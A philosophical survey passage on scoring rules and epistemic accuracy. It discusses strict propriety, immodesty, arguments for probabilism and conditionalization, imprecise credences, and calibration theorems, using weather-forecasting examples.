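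Swanson (2007), in *A Note on Gibbard's Rational Credence and the Value of Truth*, replies that believers must also stay sensitive to new evidence, which matters to a lover of truth whether or not she acts. Suppose the forecaster will see a radar image tonight, and such images are clear on 10% of nights before wet days and 90% of nights before dry ones. If she keeps her credence in rain at 80% and then updates in the usual way, she will move to 31% after a clear image and 97% after any other. By her present credences, her expected absolute-value loss after seeing the image is 0.15. If she first makes herself certain of rain, updating can never lower her credence and her expected loss is 0.20, so she does better to wait for the image even by the absolute-value score.

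In this example, at least, the need to learn gives her a reason to keep an intermediate credence only while she expects more evidence. Once the image has arrived, if she expects no more, the absolute-value score again favours certainty. Jumping to 0% after a clear image and to 100% after any other would reduce her expected loss to 0.10.

Levinstein accepts that the justification is practical and builds his account on it.

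1. Credences are valuable because of the decisions they lead to.
2. A person usually doesn't know which decisions she will face, so she values a credence by the average loss she expects from relying on it.
3. That average is a proper score, and it is strictly proper if she gives some weight to every range of decision thresholds.
4. So a person who gives some weight to every range will value credences by a strictly proper rule.

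The third step is Schervish's theorem. Levinstein also explains how a person should choose among strictly proper rules, which arguments from immodesty leave open. The choice depends on the decisions she expects to face, so she may need one rule for her credence in rain and another for her credence in a house fire. He claims only that this justification is available now, not that a purely epistemic one is impossible.

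Levinstein's account can't be used to derive the laws of probability from accuracy, because he assumes that the person is coherent, meaning that their degrees of belief already obey those laws. He assumes this because an incoherent person can be led into bets that lose money whatever happens.

### From proper to strictly proper

Like Lewis's argument, Joyce's does not deal with ties. His premises forbid a rule under which a coherent person expects other credences to do better than her own, but allow one under which she expects others to do equally well. Joyce nevertheless concludes that the rule must exclude ties as well. In *Strict Propriety is Weak*, Campbell-Moore and Levinstein (2021) make the general point that the main argument for strict propriety supports only weak propriety, which is what "proper" has meant so far.

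They also show that the gap is easy to close.

1. The rule is proper.
2. It is additive.
3. It is truth-directed.
4. So the rule is strictly proper.

The threshold reading shows why this works. Because the score is additive, we can change one credence without affecting the rest of the score, so it is enough to consider a single proposition. A proper score for a single proposition fails to be strictly proper only if some range of decision thresholds has no weight. In the earlier example, the Brier score had no weight between 60% and 90%. If it rains, a credence of 90% is closer to the truth than a credence of 60%, but both have a loss of 0.01, so the rule is not truth-directed. Any gap in the weights has the same effect, so a proper rule that is truth-directed has no gaps and is therefore strictly proper.

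Campbell-Moore and Levinstein call truth-directedness non-negotiable, and it seems hard to do without in a measure of accuracy. Additivity is more controversial. Norton gives the example of two people with five credences each. The first has an error of 0.1 on every proposition. The second has errors of 0.01 on four of them and 0.46 on the fifth. An additive rule that sums these errors gives both people a total of 0.5, so it treats them as equally inaccurate. But one could reasonably think that a single large error is either worse or less bad than several small ones.

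The theorem fails without additivity. *Truth-directedness and propriety of scoring rules does not imply strict propriety* (Pruss 2022) gives a simple counterexample. Suppose a person's credences in rain and in no rain may not add up to 1. Pruss's rule replaces them with the nearest pair that does, and gives her the Brier score of that pair. Credences of 0.8 and 0.4 get the same score as 0.7 and 0.3. The rule is truth-directed, because raising the credence in rain on a wet day, or lowering the credence in no rain, always moves the replacement pair closer to the truth. It is also proper, because every score it gives is the Brier score of some coherent pair. But it is not strictly proper, because someone with credences of 0.7 and 0.3 expects 0.8 and 0.4 to score exactly as well as her own.

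All the ties in this example involve incoherent credences. If we compare only coherent credences, Pruss's rule is the Brier score, and each coherent person expects her own credences to do best. The counterexample therefore makes no difference if we have already ruled out incoherence. But it is a serious problem for anyone who wants to use the score to show what is wrong with incoherence, because under his rule 0.8 and 0.4 are never less accurate than 0.7 and 0.3. Pruss does not find additivity very plausible, and concludes that the theorem has done little to advance that argument.

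### What the result supports

Accuracy-first epistemology tries to derive the rules of rational belief from the value of accuracy. *Accuracy-First Epistemology Without Additivity* (Pettigrew 2022) describes the common form of its arguments. The first premise is a claim about which measures of accuracy are acceptable, and the second is a claim about how accuracy bears on rationality. A theorem then shows that anyone who breaks the proposed rule has a more accurate alternative. The first premise now usually requires measures of accuracy to be strictly proper.

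*Probabilism* is the view that rational credences are coherent. The accuracy argument for it is that anyone with incoherent credences could have had coherent ones that were more accurate whatever happened. For example, someone with credences of 0.8 in rain and 0.4 in no rain has a total Brier loss of 0.20 if it rains and 1.00 if it doesn't. Credences of 0.7 and 0.3 would have reduced her loss to 0.18 or 0.98. Strict propriety guarantees that no alternative does better than coherent credences in every outcome. If an alternative did at least as well in every outcome, a person with coherent credences would expect it to be at least as accurate as her own, which a strictly proper rule doesn't allow. Earlier proofs for the general case assumed that the score was additive, continuous and strictly proper. Pettigrew proves that continuity and strict propriety are enough when there are finitely many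 possibilities. Someone who doubts additivity can therefore still use the argument, but she has to defend strict propriety without Campbell-Moore and Levinstein's theorem, which assumes additivity.

The choice among strictly proper rules affects which coherent credences are better than an incoherent pair, such as 0.8 in rain and 0.4 in no rain. Under the Brier score, the coherent alternatives that beat this pair whether or not it rains give rain a probability between 68.4% and 70.7%. Under the log score, summed over the two propositions, the range is 69.3% to 71.7%. These ranges overlap, but Levinstein reports an objection by Aaron Bronfman that there may be no alternative that is better under every acceptable rule. An incoherent person who hasn't settled on a rule could then say that any proposed replacement might be worse by some acceptable standard. Levinstein is not sure that the objection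 succeeds.

*Conditionalization* is the rule that someone who learns something should adopt her old credences conditional on what she has learned. Hilary Greaves and David Wallace derived it in 2006 from strict propriety alone, by comparing plans for responding to evidence. In the radar example, the forecaster can decide in advance what credence to adopt if the image is clear. Only cases with a clear image matter to that decision, and by her present credences it rains in 31% of them. Under a strictly proper rule, the plan with the lowest expected loss is therefore to move to 31%, as conditionalization requires. Under the absolute-value score, the best plan would be to move to 0. Pettigrew notes that the result covers only cases in which she knows beforehand which propositions she might learn, and learns each one exactly when it is true. A later argument by R. A. Briggs and Pettigrew covers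 more cases, but it assumes additivity twice, once within each set of credences and once to combine the score of the starting credences with the score of the plan. Pettigrew has since removed the first assumption but not the second.

### The charge of circularity

Norton thinks that accuracy arguments for probabilism assume their conclusion when they choose a scoring rule.

1. The premises of a valid argument are at least as strong as its conclusion, so any proof that credences must be probabilities has to contain that claim in some form.
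2. Accuracy alone does not contain it, because many truth-directed rules favour credences that are not probabilities.
3. Strictly proper rules do favour probabilities, because researchers developed them to assess or elicit forecasts that they already took to be probabilities.
4. So to insist on strictly proper rules is to assume that credences must be probabilities.

Norton supports the second premise with the family of rules that differ only in their exponent. The proof fails even with an exponent of 2.01 or 1.99, because the best-scoring credences no longer add up to 1. With an exponent of 4 and 28 possible outcomes, someone who treats the outcomes alike does best by giving each a credence of 1/4, for a total of 7. Norton thinks these results are a problem only for someone already committed to probabilities. He takes them to show that there are many ways to balance the reward for confidence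 in truths against the penalty for confidence in falsehoods.

Joyce would answer that such rules give the wrong result for a fair die. Norton replies that Minimal Coherence is a stronger demand than it appears. It requires a scoring rule to allow every coherent set of credences, and a rule that does so ends up excluding all others. He compares this to reserving places in a lifeboat for the first-class passengers, who turn out to fill it. He also disputes Joyce's claim that giving every face of the die a credence of 0 is inconsistent. In Dempster–Shafer theory, an alternative to probability theory, a belief of 0 in every outcome can represent complete ignorance.

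Other philosophers have tried to derive the acceptable rules from different conditions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Epistemic Utility Arguments for Epistemic Norms* describes two derivations that single out the Brier score, and one by Williams and Pettigrew that yields the additive, continuous, strictly proper rules. Norton expects every such derivation to need a further defence of its conditions, and that defence to need its own. Joyce's work provides some evidence for this. His first proof, in 1998, placed six conditions on measures of accuracy, and by 2009 he conceded that not all of them were well justified.

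Norton's first premise is true of every valid argument, including those that nobody would call circular, so it is not enough to show circularity. The test should be whether someone undecided about probabilism could accept the premises. She could surely accept that 1/6 is the right credence for each face of a fair die. But Norton has a point that it is less clear why she should extend the same protection to every coherent set of credences and to no incoherent ones.

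Norton's charge applies only to the use of strictly proper rules to establish probabilism, so it doesn't affect Levinstein's account, which openly assumes coherence. A person who accepts the laws of probability for some other reason, such as the threat of losing bets, can still ask whether her credences should look best by her own estimates, and Norton's argument doesn't settle that question.

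## Arguments that the requirement is too strong

Joyce starts from the premise that a person should not have to give up her credences, and derives a condition that every acceptable scoring rule must meet. Blackwell and Drucker (2017), in *When Propriety Is Improper*, accept the premise, agreeing that nobody should expect other credences to be more accurate than her own, but deny that scoring rules therefore have to be proper.

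### A demand on people, not on rules

An expected score depends on credences, which weight the outcomes, and on a scoring rule, which sets how bad each error is. Blackwell and Drucker take both from the same person. They hold that people care about truth in different ways, as they do about money, and that a scoring rule describes how a particular person cares about it. Immodesty then requires that nobody have credences and values that together make other credences look more accurate than her own.

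Someone who values accuracy by the absolute-value score and is 80% confident of rain is not immodest, because she expects a report of 100% to score better than her own credence. She could fix this by valuing accuracy differently, for instance by the Brier score. But she could also keep the absolute-value score and become certain of rain, since she would then expect a loss of 0. A credence of 50% would also work, because every report would then have an expected loss of 0.5. So if ties are allowed, a person can be immodest under an improper rule as long as she avoids credences for which another report has a lower expected loss. Propriety is a much stronger requirement, because it rules out this problem for everyone with coherent credences.

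A theorist might answer that some values are simply the right ones. Blackwell and Drucker reply that Lewis's comparison with consumer magazines is persuasive because the thinker can see, by her own standards, that she has a better alternative. She can't see this if the standards are someone else's. And the argument is circular if the theorist picked those standards because they make coherent credences immodest.

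These critics are right that the demand on people does not entail the demand on rules. But their version lets people meet the demand in strange ways. Someone who knows that a coin has an 80% chance of landing heads, and who measures accuracy by the absolute-value score, could meet it by becoming certain of heads. Joyce appealed to known chances to rule this out, because 80% is the right credence for her however she measures accuracy.

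### Credences that no known chance could justify

That appeal assumes that, for any set of coherent credences, someone could know that the objective chances match it. Blackwell and Drucker give three kinds of coherent credences for which no one could know this.

Someone might be certain that a coin's chance of landing heads is 1 and also certain that it will land tails. The laws of probability allow this because they do not connect propositions about chances with propositions about outcomes. But nobody who matched their credences to the chances could have both of these credences.

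The Moore-paradoxical proposition "it is raining and I have a very low credence that it is raining" could have a high chance of being true, for instance if something in my brain makes me likely to overlook the rain. I still could not reasonably be confident of it.

Once an event is settled, its chance is 0 or 1. The chance that Abraham Lincoln was assassinated, for example, is now 1. So someone who is 70% confident that a past event happened can't base that confidence on knowing that its chance is 70%.

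The example about the past is weaker than the other two, since a historian with patchy records can reasonably be 70% confident that something happened. It shows only that something other than known chances must make her credence reasonable. Blackwell and Drucker consider replacing the chances with a trusted expert, who can be uncertain about the past. The Moore-paradoxical cases are still a problem, as is a version of the defiant case in which someone knows the expert's credence and adopts a different one. An expert also could not reasonably hold just any coherent credences, since some of them ignore everything learned from experience.

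These examples refute Joyce's premise as he states it, but he can replace it with a weaker one. Suppose a machine prints one of four symbols with known chances. Those chances could be any four numbers that add up to 1, including the numbers that the defiant thinker gives to the four combinations of heads or tails with "the chance is 1" being true or false. A rule that depends only on credences and truth values gives the same scores in both cases, so if it makes her modest, it also makes someone who knows the machine's chances modest. Joyce therefore only needs known chances to justify every pattern of numbers for some subject, not for every subject. But he must then assume that acceptable rules ignore subject matter. Levinstein would reject that assumption, since he allows one rule for rain and another for house fires.

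### The thinker who updated wrongly

Blackwell and Drucker also argue directly that propriety is false. The radar example from the previous section can illustrate their case. The forecaster is 80% confident of rain and sees a clear image, so she should move to 31%, but she is tired and moves only to 60%. When she later realizes her mistake, it seems rational for her to switch to 31%. By her present credence of 60%, however, she expects a Brier loss of 0.24 from staying and 0.32 from switching, and staying also has the lower expected loss under every other strictly proper rule. If a rational person never moves to credences that she expects to be less accurate, the forecaster has to stay at 60%. A rule that is proper but not strictly proper could give the two credences the same expected loss, but it would be an odd coincidence if it did so in every such case.

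One could object that if she is so ready to drop the 60%, she does not really hold it. Blackwell and Drucker answer that people can have credences they don't endorse. A drunk man may accept a friend's judgement that he shouldn't drive while still feeling sure he would get home safely.

A better objection is that the discovery is itself evidence. Suppose her credence in rain was already 31% conditional on a correct update having taken her to 31%. When she learns that a correct update would have done so, she moves to 31% by ordinary conditionalization, which is as compatible with strict propriety as learning from the radar. Blackwell and Drucker reply that she need not have had this conditional credence, since she may never have thought about botching an update and rationality doesn't require her to foresee it. If she forms the conditional credence only after the discovery, she is again adopting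 credences that she expects to be less accurate than her present ones. They also resist the suggestion that propriety applies only to ideal thinkers, because it would then have little bearing on ordinary people.

This reply sets too high a standard for having a conditional credence. Most people who have never considered the matter would, if asked, trust a correct calculation over a botched one, and that disposition is good evidence that they already have the conditional credence. A thinker who lacks even the disposition is a harder case, but giving up propriety does not help her. Under a rule by which someone with a credence of 60% expects 31% to score better, she would have had a reason to move to 31% before she discovered any mistake. And someone who values accuracy by the Brier score faces the same difficulty whether or not everyone else has to use a proper rule. The case is more of a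 problem for the assumption that a person should never adopt credences she now expects to be less accurate, which Blackwell and Drucker also rely on in their own argument for immodesty.

### The comparison with practical decisions

In practical decision theory, a person's credences and desires together determine which option has the highest expected value. Blackwell and Drucker suggest that the counterpart of propriety there would permit only desires under which every intention a coherent person might form has the highest expected value. Nobody would accept this, because people often intend things that are bad by their own standards. They may be too lazy to compare their options, be weak-willed, or follow a poor decision rule. They may also misjudge what they want, like a person who takes up number theory and finds that she only admired people who loved it. We want to criticize such people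 without saying that their desires are unacceptable. Blackwell and Drucker think people go wrong in the same ways when forming beliefs, and that a proper rule makes such criticism impossible because every coherent thinker's credences look best to her by that rule.

But a difference between intentions and credences weakens the comparison. An intention to take an umbrella does not supply estimates of how good the options are, whereas a credence in rain is both what is assessed and the source of the estimates. When a person changes her credences, she also changes the standpoint from which she assesses them, so it is not absurd that she should expect any coherent credences she holds to score best. A proper rule also leaves room for criticism, since Lewis's crystal-gazer can have coherent, immodest credences and still be at fault for ignoring her evidence.

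Blackwell and Drucker draw a broader and more persuasive conclusion from the comparison. A murderer can use decision theory to work out how to get what he wants, but his actions are still unethical. They propose a similar division between epistemic decision theory and epistemology. In their example, Clara, an atheist scientist, can win a research grant only if she sincerely becomes a Christian, and the research would give her many more accurate beliefs. Converting may be the best way to get the accuracy she wants according to epistemic decision theory, but the rules of epistemology forbid it because her evidence does not support Christianity. Those rules can likewise forbid someone who prefers the absolute-value score to become certain of heads. This deals with the strange repairs, but it means giving up the accuracy-first hope of deriving the rules of rational belief from expected accuracy,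 which Blackwell and Drucker are content to do.

### Credences given as ranges

So far a credence has been a single number, but some philosophers, including Joyce, think that weak evidence often does not justify that much precision. Suppose you know that three of the ten balls in an urn are red but know nothing about the other seven. The chance of drawing red is at least 30%, and on this view your credence should be imprecise, meaning that it is the whole range from 30% to 100%.

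In 2012 Teddy Seidenfeld, Mark Schervish and Joseph Kadane proved that no continuous rule with real numbers as scores is strictly proper for imprecise credences. Mayo-Wilson and Wheeler, in *Scoring imprecise credences*, prove a slightly more general version, which rests on five assumptions:

- A belief state can be any range of probabilities, including a single point.
- Its inaccuracy is one number, which depends only on the range and on whether the proposition is true.
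- Similar ranges have similar inaccuracy.
- If a thinker regards one state as rational on grounds of accuracy, she also regards as rational any state that is at least as accurate whatever the truth.
- A rational thinker regards only her own state as rational on those grounds. This is strict immodesty.

The proof that these assumptions conflict has two steps. The first shows that no two different ranges can have the same loss if it rains. Suppose two did. One of them would then have a loss at least as low as the other's if it stays dry, so it would be at least as accurate in either case. Anyone who held the other range would have to regard this one as rational too, which strict immodesty forbids.

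Some different ranges must have the same loss. Consider two routes from the range 20–40% to the range 60–80%. One slides both ends up together, and the other raises the upper end to 80% and then the lower end to 60%. The routes share only their starting and finishing ranges. Since similar ranges have similar losses, the loss changes without jumps along each route. Each route therefore passes through a range whose loss is halfway between those of the starting and finishing ranges, which gives two different ranges with the same loss. This happens because the two ends of a range can vary separately, while a score is a single number.

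Small exceptions to the assumptions do not avoid the conflict. Mayo-Wilson and Wheeler allow infinite losses, and they show that a rule that avoids the conflict by having jumps would need jumps in every region of belief states, however small. Their result does not assume that people maximize expected value, and it also applies to other models of belief, including the Dempster–Shafer theory that Norton used against Joyce.

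Joyce would give up the assumption that inaccuracy is one number. If a credence is a range, its inaccuracy can be a range as well. Under the Brier score, a credence between 1/3 and 2/3 that it will rain would have a loss between 0.11 and 0.44, whether or not it rains. But such scores often can't be compared. A precise credence of 50% has a loss of 0.25, which lies inside that range, so neither credence counts as more accurate. Mayo-Wilson and Wheeler add that the same reasoning would apply to precise credences. Someone who is right about the climate of Seattle and wrong about the geography of Germany is accurate in one respect and inaccurate in another, and how to combine the two errors into a single number depends on what one cares about. If that rules out numerical scores for imprecise credences, it also rules them out for precise ones, and most accuracy arguments for probabilism and conditionalization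 depend on those scores.

Mayo-Wilson and Wheeler would replace strict immodesty with mild immodesty, which requires a rational thinker to regard her own state as rational but lets her regard other states as rational too. They point out that Joyce's argument against self-undermining credences supports only the mild version, and that the demand for a unique best report came from experimenters who wanted to elicit honest answers.

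Mild immodesty alone is very permissive, since even a rule that gives every belief a score of 7 satisfies it. So they add conditions that tie accuracy to the truth. For example, adding probabilities further from the truth to a range must not make it more accurate. They then prove that every imprecise credence has the same score as some precise credence within its range. One such rule scores a range by its midpoint, so 40–80% gets the same score as 60%. Suppose instead that a range scored the same as one precise credence if it rained and the same as a different one if it didn't. Then some credence between those two would be either more accurate than the range in both cases or less accurate in both, and mild immodesty excludes both possibilities.

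The result means that accuracy gives no reason to prefer imprecise credences to precise ones. Under the midpoint rule, complete ignorance (0–100%) scores the same as a firm 50%, so a forecaster has no incentive to report one rather than the other. Mayo-Wilson and Wheeler accept this, because they think ranges reflect the quality of evidence rather than accuracy. In their example, a historian knows that President Chester Arthur wore mutton chops, while someone else believes it only because he thinks all nineteenth-century presidents did. Their beliefs about Arthur are equally accurate, but the historian's has far better support. This is a good reason to value imprecise credences for something other than accuracy, but it does not help those who think only accuracy matters.

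Miriam Schoenfield had already argued, from different assumptions, that accuracy gives no reason to prefer imprecise credences, and Mayo-Wilson and Wheeler draw on her result in their proof. Pérez Carballo reports a later generalization by Berger and Das, which says that for every imprecise credence, some precise credence is at least as accurate whatever happens. He also notes that these results and the original theorem all assume that in each possible situation, some precise credences are strictly better than all others. This assumption is natural if the question is fixed and accuracy is all that counts, because nothing is then better than certainty of the truth.

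### Does caring about accuracy exclude improper rules?

Patrick Maher rejects propriety as well as strict immodesty. In a 2002 reply to Joyce's first proof, he defended the absolute-value score as a natural measure of accuracy and argued that Joyce had given no good reason to accept the conditions that exclude it.

An example from Daoust and Côté-Bouchard, in *Epistemic Consequentialism, Veritism, and Scoring Rules*, seems to support him. Three events all happen. One weather channel gave them probabilities of 60%, 50% and 40%, and a rival gave them 100%, 100% and 10%. Daoust and Côté-Bouchard would rather watch the rival, which also does better on the absolute-value score, with a loss of 0.9 against 1.5. The first channel does slightly better on the Brier score, with a loss of 0.77 against 0.81. But preferring the rival doesn't require giving up strict propriety. The spherical score is also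 strictly proper, and it gives a reward of q/√(q² + (1 − q)²) for assigning probability q to a true proposition. The rival does better on this score too, with a total reward of 2.11 against 2.09.

Daoust and Côté-Bouchard have a more general argument, based on how teachers mark exams. All teachers want accurate answers, but they mark in different ways. If a right answer earns a point and a wrong one loses nothing, a student should guess whenever she doesn't know. With three options, a blind guess earns a third of a point on average. If a wrong answer loses a point, the same guess loses a third of a point on average. This system may be better for training doctors. Other teachers let students stake more points on answers they are sure of, so that students learn what they know. Wanting accuracy isn't enough to settle which system to use, so teachers choose by their other aims.

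Daoust and Côté-Bouchard think the same is true of credences. Their "liberal" rule is the loss |outcome − credence|^1.5, and their "conservative" rule uses the exponent 3. Both are truth-directed. If someone knows that an event has a 70% chance, their expected loss is lowest at a credence of about 84% under the liberal rule and about 60% under the conservative rule. Daoust and Côté-Bouchard suggest that if stockbrokers may take risks and engineers should avoid them, the two could be scored by different rules. They conclude that one cannot hold both that accuracy is the only epistemic value and that only strictly proper rules are legitimate.

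The exam systems do not support improper rules as well as this suggests. Suppose we give each set of credences the mark that a student would get by acting on them. She can't expect a better mark from acting on credences other than her own, so each of these systems is proper, though not strictly. The systems differ in how confident a student must be before it is worth answering. If a wrong answer loses no marks, it is worth answering with any chance of being right, and if it loses a point, she needs to be more than 50% confident. A teacher of engineers can therefore encourage caution with a proper rule that gives more weight to high thresholds. The conservative rule instead favours a credence of 60% in an event that the engineer knows to have a 70% chance.

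Daoust and Côté-Bouchard make a stronger case when they examine the arguments for strict propriety one by one. Joyce excludes the liberal and conservative rules because they make reasonable credences modest. Daoust and Côté-Bouchard object that if accuracy is the only epistemic value, self-trust can matter only as a means to accuracy, yet Joyce treats its absence as a defect in its own right. Joyce could answer that he is using clear cases of rational credence to find out which measure is correct, much as one might reject a thermometer that gives the wrong reading for boiling water, and is not adding self-trust as another value. Daoust and Côté-Bouchard think the clear cases can be explained instead by the fact that people value rationality as well as accuracy. Both explanations fit the cases, so the objection supports Gibbard's view that a love of truth alone does not exclude the liberal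 rule, but it doesn't show that the rule is a good measure of accuracy.

Daoust and Côté-Bouchard make a similar complaint about Pettigrew's argument from calibration. Pettigrew proposes that accuracy depends partly on how close credences are to well-calibrated ones, and partly on how close those well-calibrated credences are to the truth. They reply that he has added a second goal, since someone who cared only about the truth would have no reason to value closeness to calibration. For example, Bonnie and Clyde know that one of the two toadstools in their garden is edible, and it is in fact the first. Bonnie gives each a credence of 50%, which matches the frequency. Clyde gives the first 90% and the second 20%, so he is less well calibrated, but his total Brier loss is 0.05 and hers is 0.50.

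They object to Levinstein's practical argument with the case of someone who has ten seconds to live and could form a belief about whether a certain forest has an even number of giant sequoias. She knows that nothing depends on it, so no decision threshold has any weight, and Levinstein's derivation of strict propriety fails. This is a fair limit on his argument, but it does not support the liberal rule. With no weight on any threshold, every credence gets the same practical score, so the resulting rule is still proper, though not strictly.

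Some improper rules are also attractive for scoring forecasts after the event, because they give credit for probability placed near the true answer. Douven's *Scoring in Context* considers three teachers predicting a student's grade, which turns out to be a C. All of them gave C a probability of 40%. David gave B 50% and A 10%, Emma did the reverse, and Frank gave A and B 30% each. All three get the same log score, and Frank gets the best Brier score, but David seems to have come closest, because B is nearer to C than A is. A rule can reflect this by penalizing probability more heavily the further it is from the true grade.

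Douven proves that every squared-error rule weighted in this way is improper. Under one such rule, David expects to improve his score by moving from 10%, 50% and 40% for the grades A, B and C to about 15%, 55% and 31%. From there he expects to improve it by moving again, and he ends up at about 8%, 83% and 8%. Emma and Frank would reach exactly the same figures, so the rule would erase the differences between the three opinions.

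Douven agrees that this makes such rules useless for self-assessment, but thinks that a television network could still use one to compare past forecasts if the forecasters did not know about it. Secrecy keeps the forecasters from adjusting their reports to suit the rule, but the comparison would still be unfair. If it rains on 80% of the days, the absolute-value score ranks a reckless forecaster who always says 100% above an honest one who says 80%, and the network would hire the reckless one. For grades, there is also a strictly proper alternative, the ranked probability score, which compares cumulative probabilities (A, then A or B, and so on). It gives David a loss of 0.185, Frank 0.225 and Emma 0.305. Douven notes that it is less flexible, because the order of the grades alone determines how far apart they count as being.

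### The case for demanding more

Strict propriety may also be too weak. It compares a forecaster's credences only with other credences in the same propositions, but she could also have had no opinion on some of them. Pérez Carballo (2022), in *Downwards Propriety in Epistemic Utility Theory*, asks why the comparison includes every possible credence in, say, rain. The reason must be that she is in some sense able to have each of them, even if she has not considered them all and could not adopt them at will. In that sense, she is also able to have no credence in rain. So if her credences should not look worse to her than the alternatives, they should not look worse than having no opinion either.

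Many strictly proper rules, including the Brier and log scores, fail this test. A forecaster who is 80% confident of rain expects a total Brier loss of 0.32 when we add her losses for rain and for no rain. If her only opinion were that it will either rain or not, her loss would be 0. So anyone who is uncertain expects a lower loss from having no opinion on the question, even if we average the losses over propositions instead of adding them.

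The spherical score passes, because she expects a total reward of 1.65 from her opinion about rain and only 1 from the truism. But adding up the rewards gives her a reason to want more opinions. Suppose she also divided her 20% for a dry day equally between a windy one and a calm one. Her credence in rain would then be enough to give an expected total of 2.64, whatever she thought about the wind.

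Pérez Carballo proves that this conflict is unavoidable. No continuous rule makes every coherent thinker expect her own credences to score better than any others, including credences in more or fewer propositions. This is true even if she judges opinions she lacks by the worst score that her existing credences allow. If a continuous, proper rule always makes people expect to lose by dropping opinions, there is always some way of adding opinions that looks better than what she has, even by this cautious estimate, as the even split between windy and calm does here.

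Pérez Carballo does not claim that rules ought to meet these stronger demands, and no rule can meet the most ambitious of them. One could also reply that immodesty concerns how accurately a person answers a question, not which questions she should have a view on. But that restriction needs its own defence, because it doesn't follow from the idea that credences should not undermine themselves. In *Downwards Propriety*, Pérez Carballo argues that any derivation of probabilism purely from what is valuable needs at least the condition that dropping opinions never looks better, and that widely shared assumptions about epistemic value don't justify this condition on purely value-based grounds.

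### If ties are allowed

Many of these critics agree that the standard arguments for immodesty do not exclude ties. However, weakening the requirement from strictly proper to proper would not answer Maher's objection, because the absolute-value score is not even proper, and neither are the liberal and conservative rules.

For precise credences, the weaker requirement often makes no difference. Campbell-Moore and Levinstein prove that a proper measure is strictly proper if it is additive and truth-directed, so the usual arguments for probabilism and conditionalization still apply. Mayo-Wilson and Wheeler also think mild immodesty is compatible with accuracy arguments for many epistemic norms.

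Without those two conditions, a proper rule still guarantees that no alternative to coherent credences is strictly better in every outcome, so a coherent person never has that reason to abandon them. But the rule may not show that anything is wrong with incoherence, as Pruss's counterexample illustrates.

Conditionalization similarly becomes optional under the rule that gives a penalty of 1 for a forecast on the wrong side of 50% and 0 for one on the right side. The forecaster's plan to move to 31% after a clear radar image has an expected loss of 0.31 in those cases, and no plan has a lower one. But a plan to move to 5% or 45% does equally well, so the rule allows her to conditionalize without requiring it. An employer who paid her by this rule would learn only which side of 50% she was on.

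## Why expecting to be accurate does not make a forecaster calibrated

Immodesty concerns the score a forecaster expects by her own credences, but her actual score depends on how often the events happen. Suppose she gives 90% to each of many events, and 60% of them happen. She expects a Brier loss of 0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.81 = 0.09 per event, but her actual average is 0.6 × 0.01 + 0.4 × 0.81 = 0.33. If she had given each event 60%, her average loss would have been 0.6 × 0.16 + 0.4 × 0.36 = 0.24.

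She could not have discovered this from her own credences, which give saying 60% an expected loss of 0.18, twice that of saying 90%. She was strictly immodest throughout, but so is everyone with coherent credences under a strictly proper rule, whether or not they are calibrated. Immodesty is therefore no evidence of calibration. Switching to another strictly proper rule would not have helped her notice the problem either. Under the log score, she expects to lose 0.33 but actually loses 0.98, and she would have lost 0.67 by saying 60%.

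### Certain of being calibrated

A coherent forecaster can also be certain that she is calibrated. Dawid (1982), in *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian*, considers a forecaster who starts with probabilities for every possible course of the weather. Each evening she derives tomorrow's forecast by conditionalizing on everything she has seen, including the outcomes of her earlier forecasts. Her calibration is checked on a set of test days, such as the days on which she says about 90%, or the days that follow rain. The set can be chosen by any rule that decides whether to include a day before anyone knows that day's weather. Dawid proved that her own probabilities make her certain that, if the test days never run out, the gap between her average forecast for those days and the share of them that are wet will shrink to zero.

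The proof looks at her error on each day, which is the outcome (1 or 0) minus her forecast. Her forecast is her expectation of the outcome given all she knows, so she always expects the next error to be zero, whatever the earlier errors were. This makes the errors uncorrelated under her own probabilities. Each has a variance of at most 1/4, so the average of n errors has a variance of at most 1/(4n), which shrinks to zero as n grows. She therefore gives a high probability to her average error being close to zero over many days, and Dawid uses a stronger convergence theorem to get from high probability to certainty. If she says 90% on a thousand days, she expects the share of wet days to be within a few percentage points of 90%, and a share of 60% would be more than thirty standard deviations away.

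The theorem depends on feedback. Suppose a coin has either two heads or two tails, with a 50% chance of each, and a forecaster must forecast a hundred tosses in advance. She gives heads 50% on every toss but is certain that the share of heads will be either 0 or 100%. If she could watch the tosses, she would correct her forecasts after the first one. *A Subjectivist View of Calibration* (Kadane and Lichtenstein, 1982) reviews the theorems for forecasters without feedback. Such a forecaster, if she regards a set of events as interchangeable, expects to be calibrated on them only if she also regards them as independent.

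Dawid thought his theorem counted against coherence. He accepted a version of what the statistician Dennis Lindley called Cromwell's rule, which forbids giving zero probability to anything that might really happen. Miscalibration might really happen, but a coherent forecaster gives it zero probability. She also can't use her record to adjust a probability she has already reached. Suppose it rained on only 60% of the days when she gave rain a 90% chance. The next time she arrives at 90%, she can't coherently lower it to 60%, because she already took her record into account in reaching 90%. Dawid concluded that recalibrating is incoherent and that forecasters should be willing to do it anyway. They should treat their own probabilities like a computer program for medical diagnosis, which doctors use while it works and replace when it fails. He admitted that nothing guarantees the replacement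 will do better.

In a comment printed with Dawid's paper, Joseph Kadane defended coherence as a mild requirement, which even someone who is sure that it will rain on every odd-numbered day and on no even-numbered day can meet. The theorem also assumes that the forecaster has decided in advance how she would respond to every possible record and every future discovery in meteorology, which nobody could do. This makes recalibration less paradoxical, because a real forecaster who abandons her 90% after a bad run never had a complete plan to break. For the same reason, real forecasters can't use the theorem to justify being certain of their calibration.

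Dawid had left open whether some coherent forecaster could be calibrated for every possible sequence of weather. Oakes (1985), in *Self-Calibrating Priors Do Not Exist*, showed that none could. In a simple version of the argument, the weather depends on each day's forecast. It snows whenever the forecast chance of snow is below 50% and does not snow otherwise, so the forecasts cannot match how often it snows.

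In *Failure of Calibration Is Typical*, Belot strengthens this result with a game. Two players take turns extending the weather record, each adding as many days as she likes. On each of her turns, the second player uses nature's trick until the forecaster's average error is at least 25 percentage points on either the low-forecast days or the high-forecast days. The first player can't prevent this, so the forecaster is not calibrated on the finished record. Mathematicians call a set of records meagre if the second player can always keep the finished record out of it, and they often treat meagre sets as negligibly small. The records on which a forecaster is calibrated therefore form a meagre set, yet the forecaster is certain that the actual record will be one of them. Belot doubts that this certainty is rational. In *Bayesian Orgulity*, Belot (2013) makes a similar complaint about theorems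 showing that coherent thinkers expect to converge on the truth, because these theorems make a kind of arrogance a requirement of rationality.

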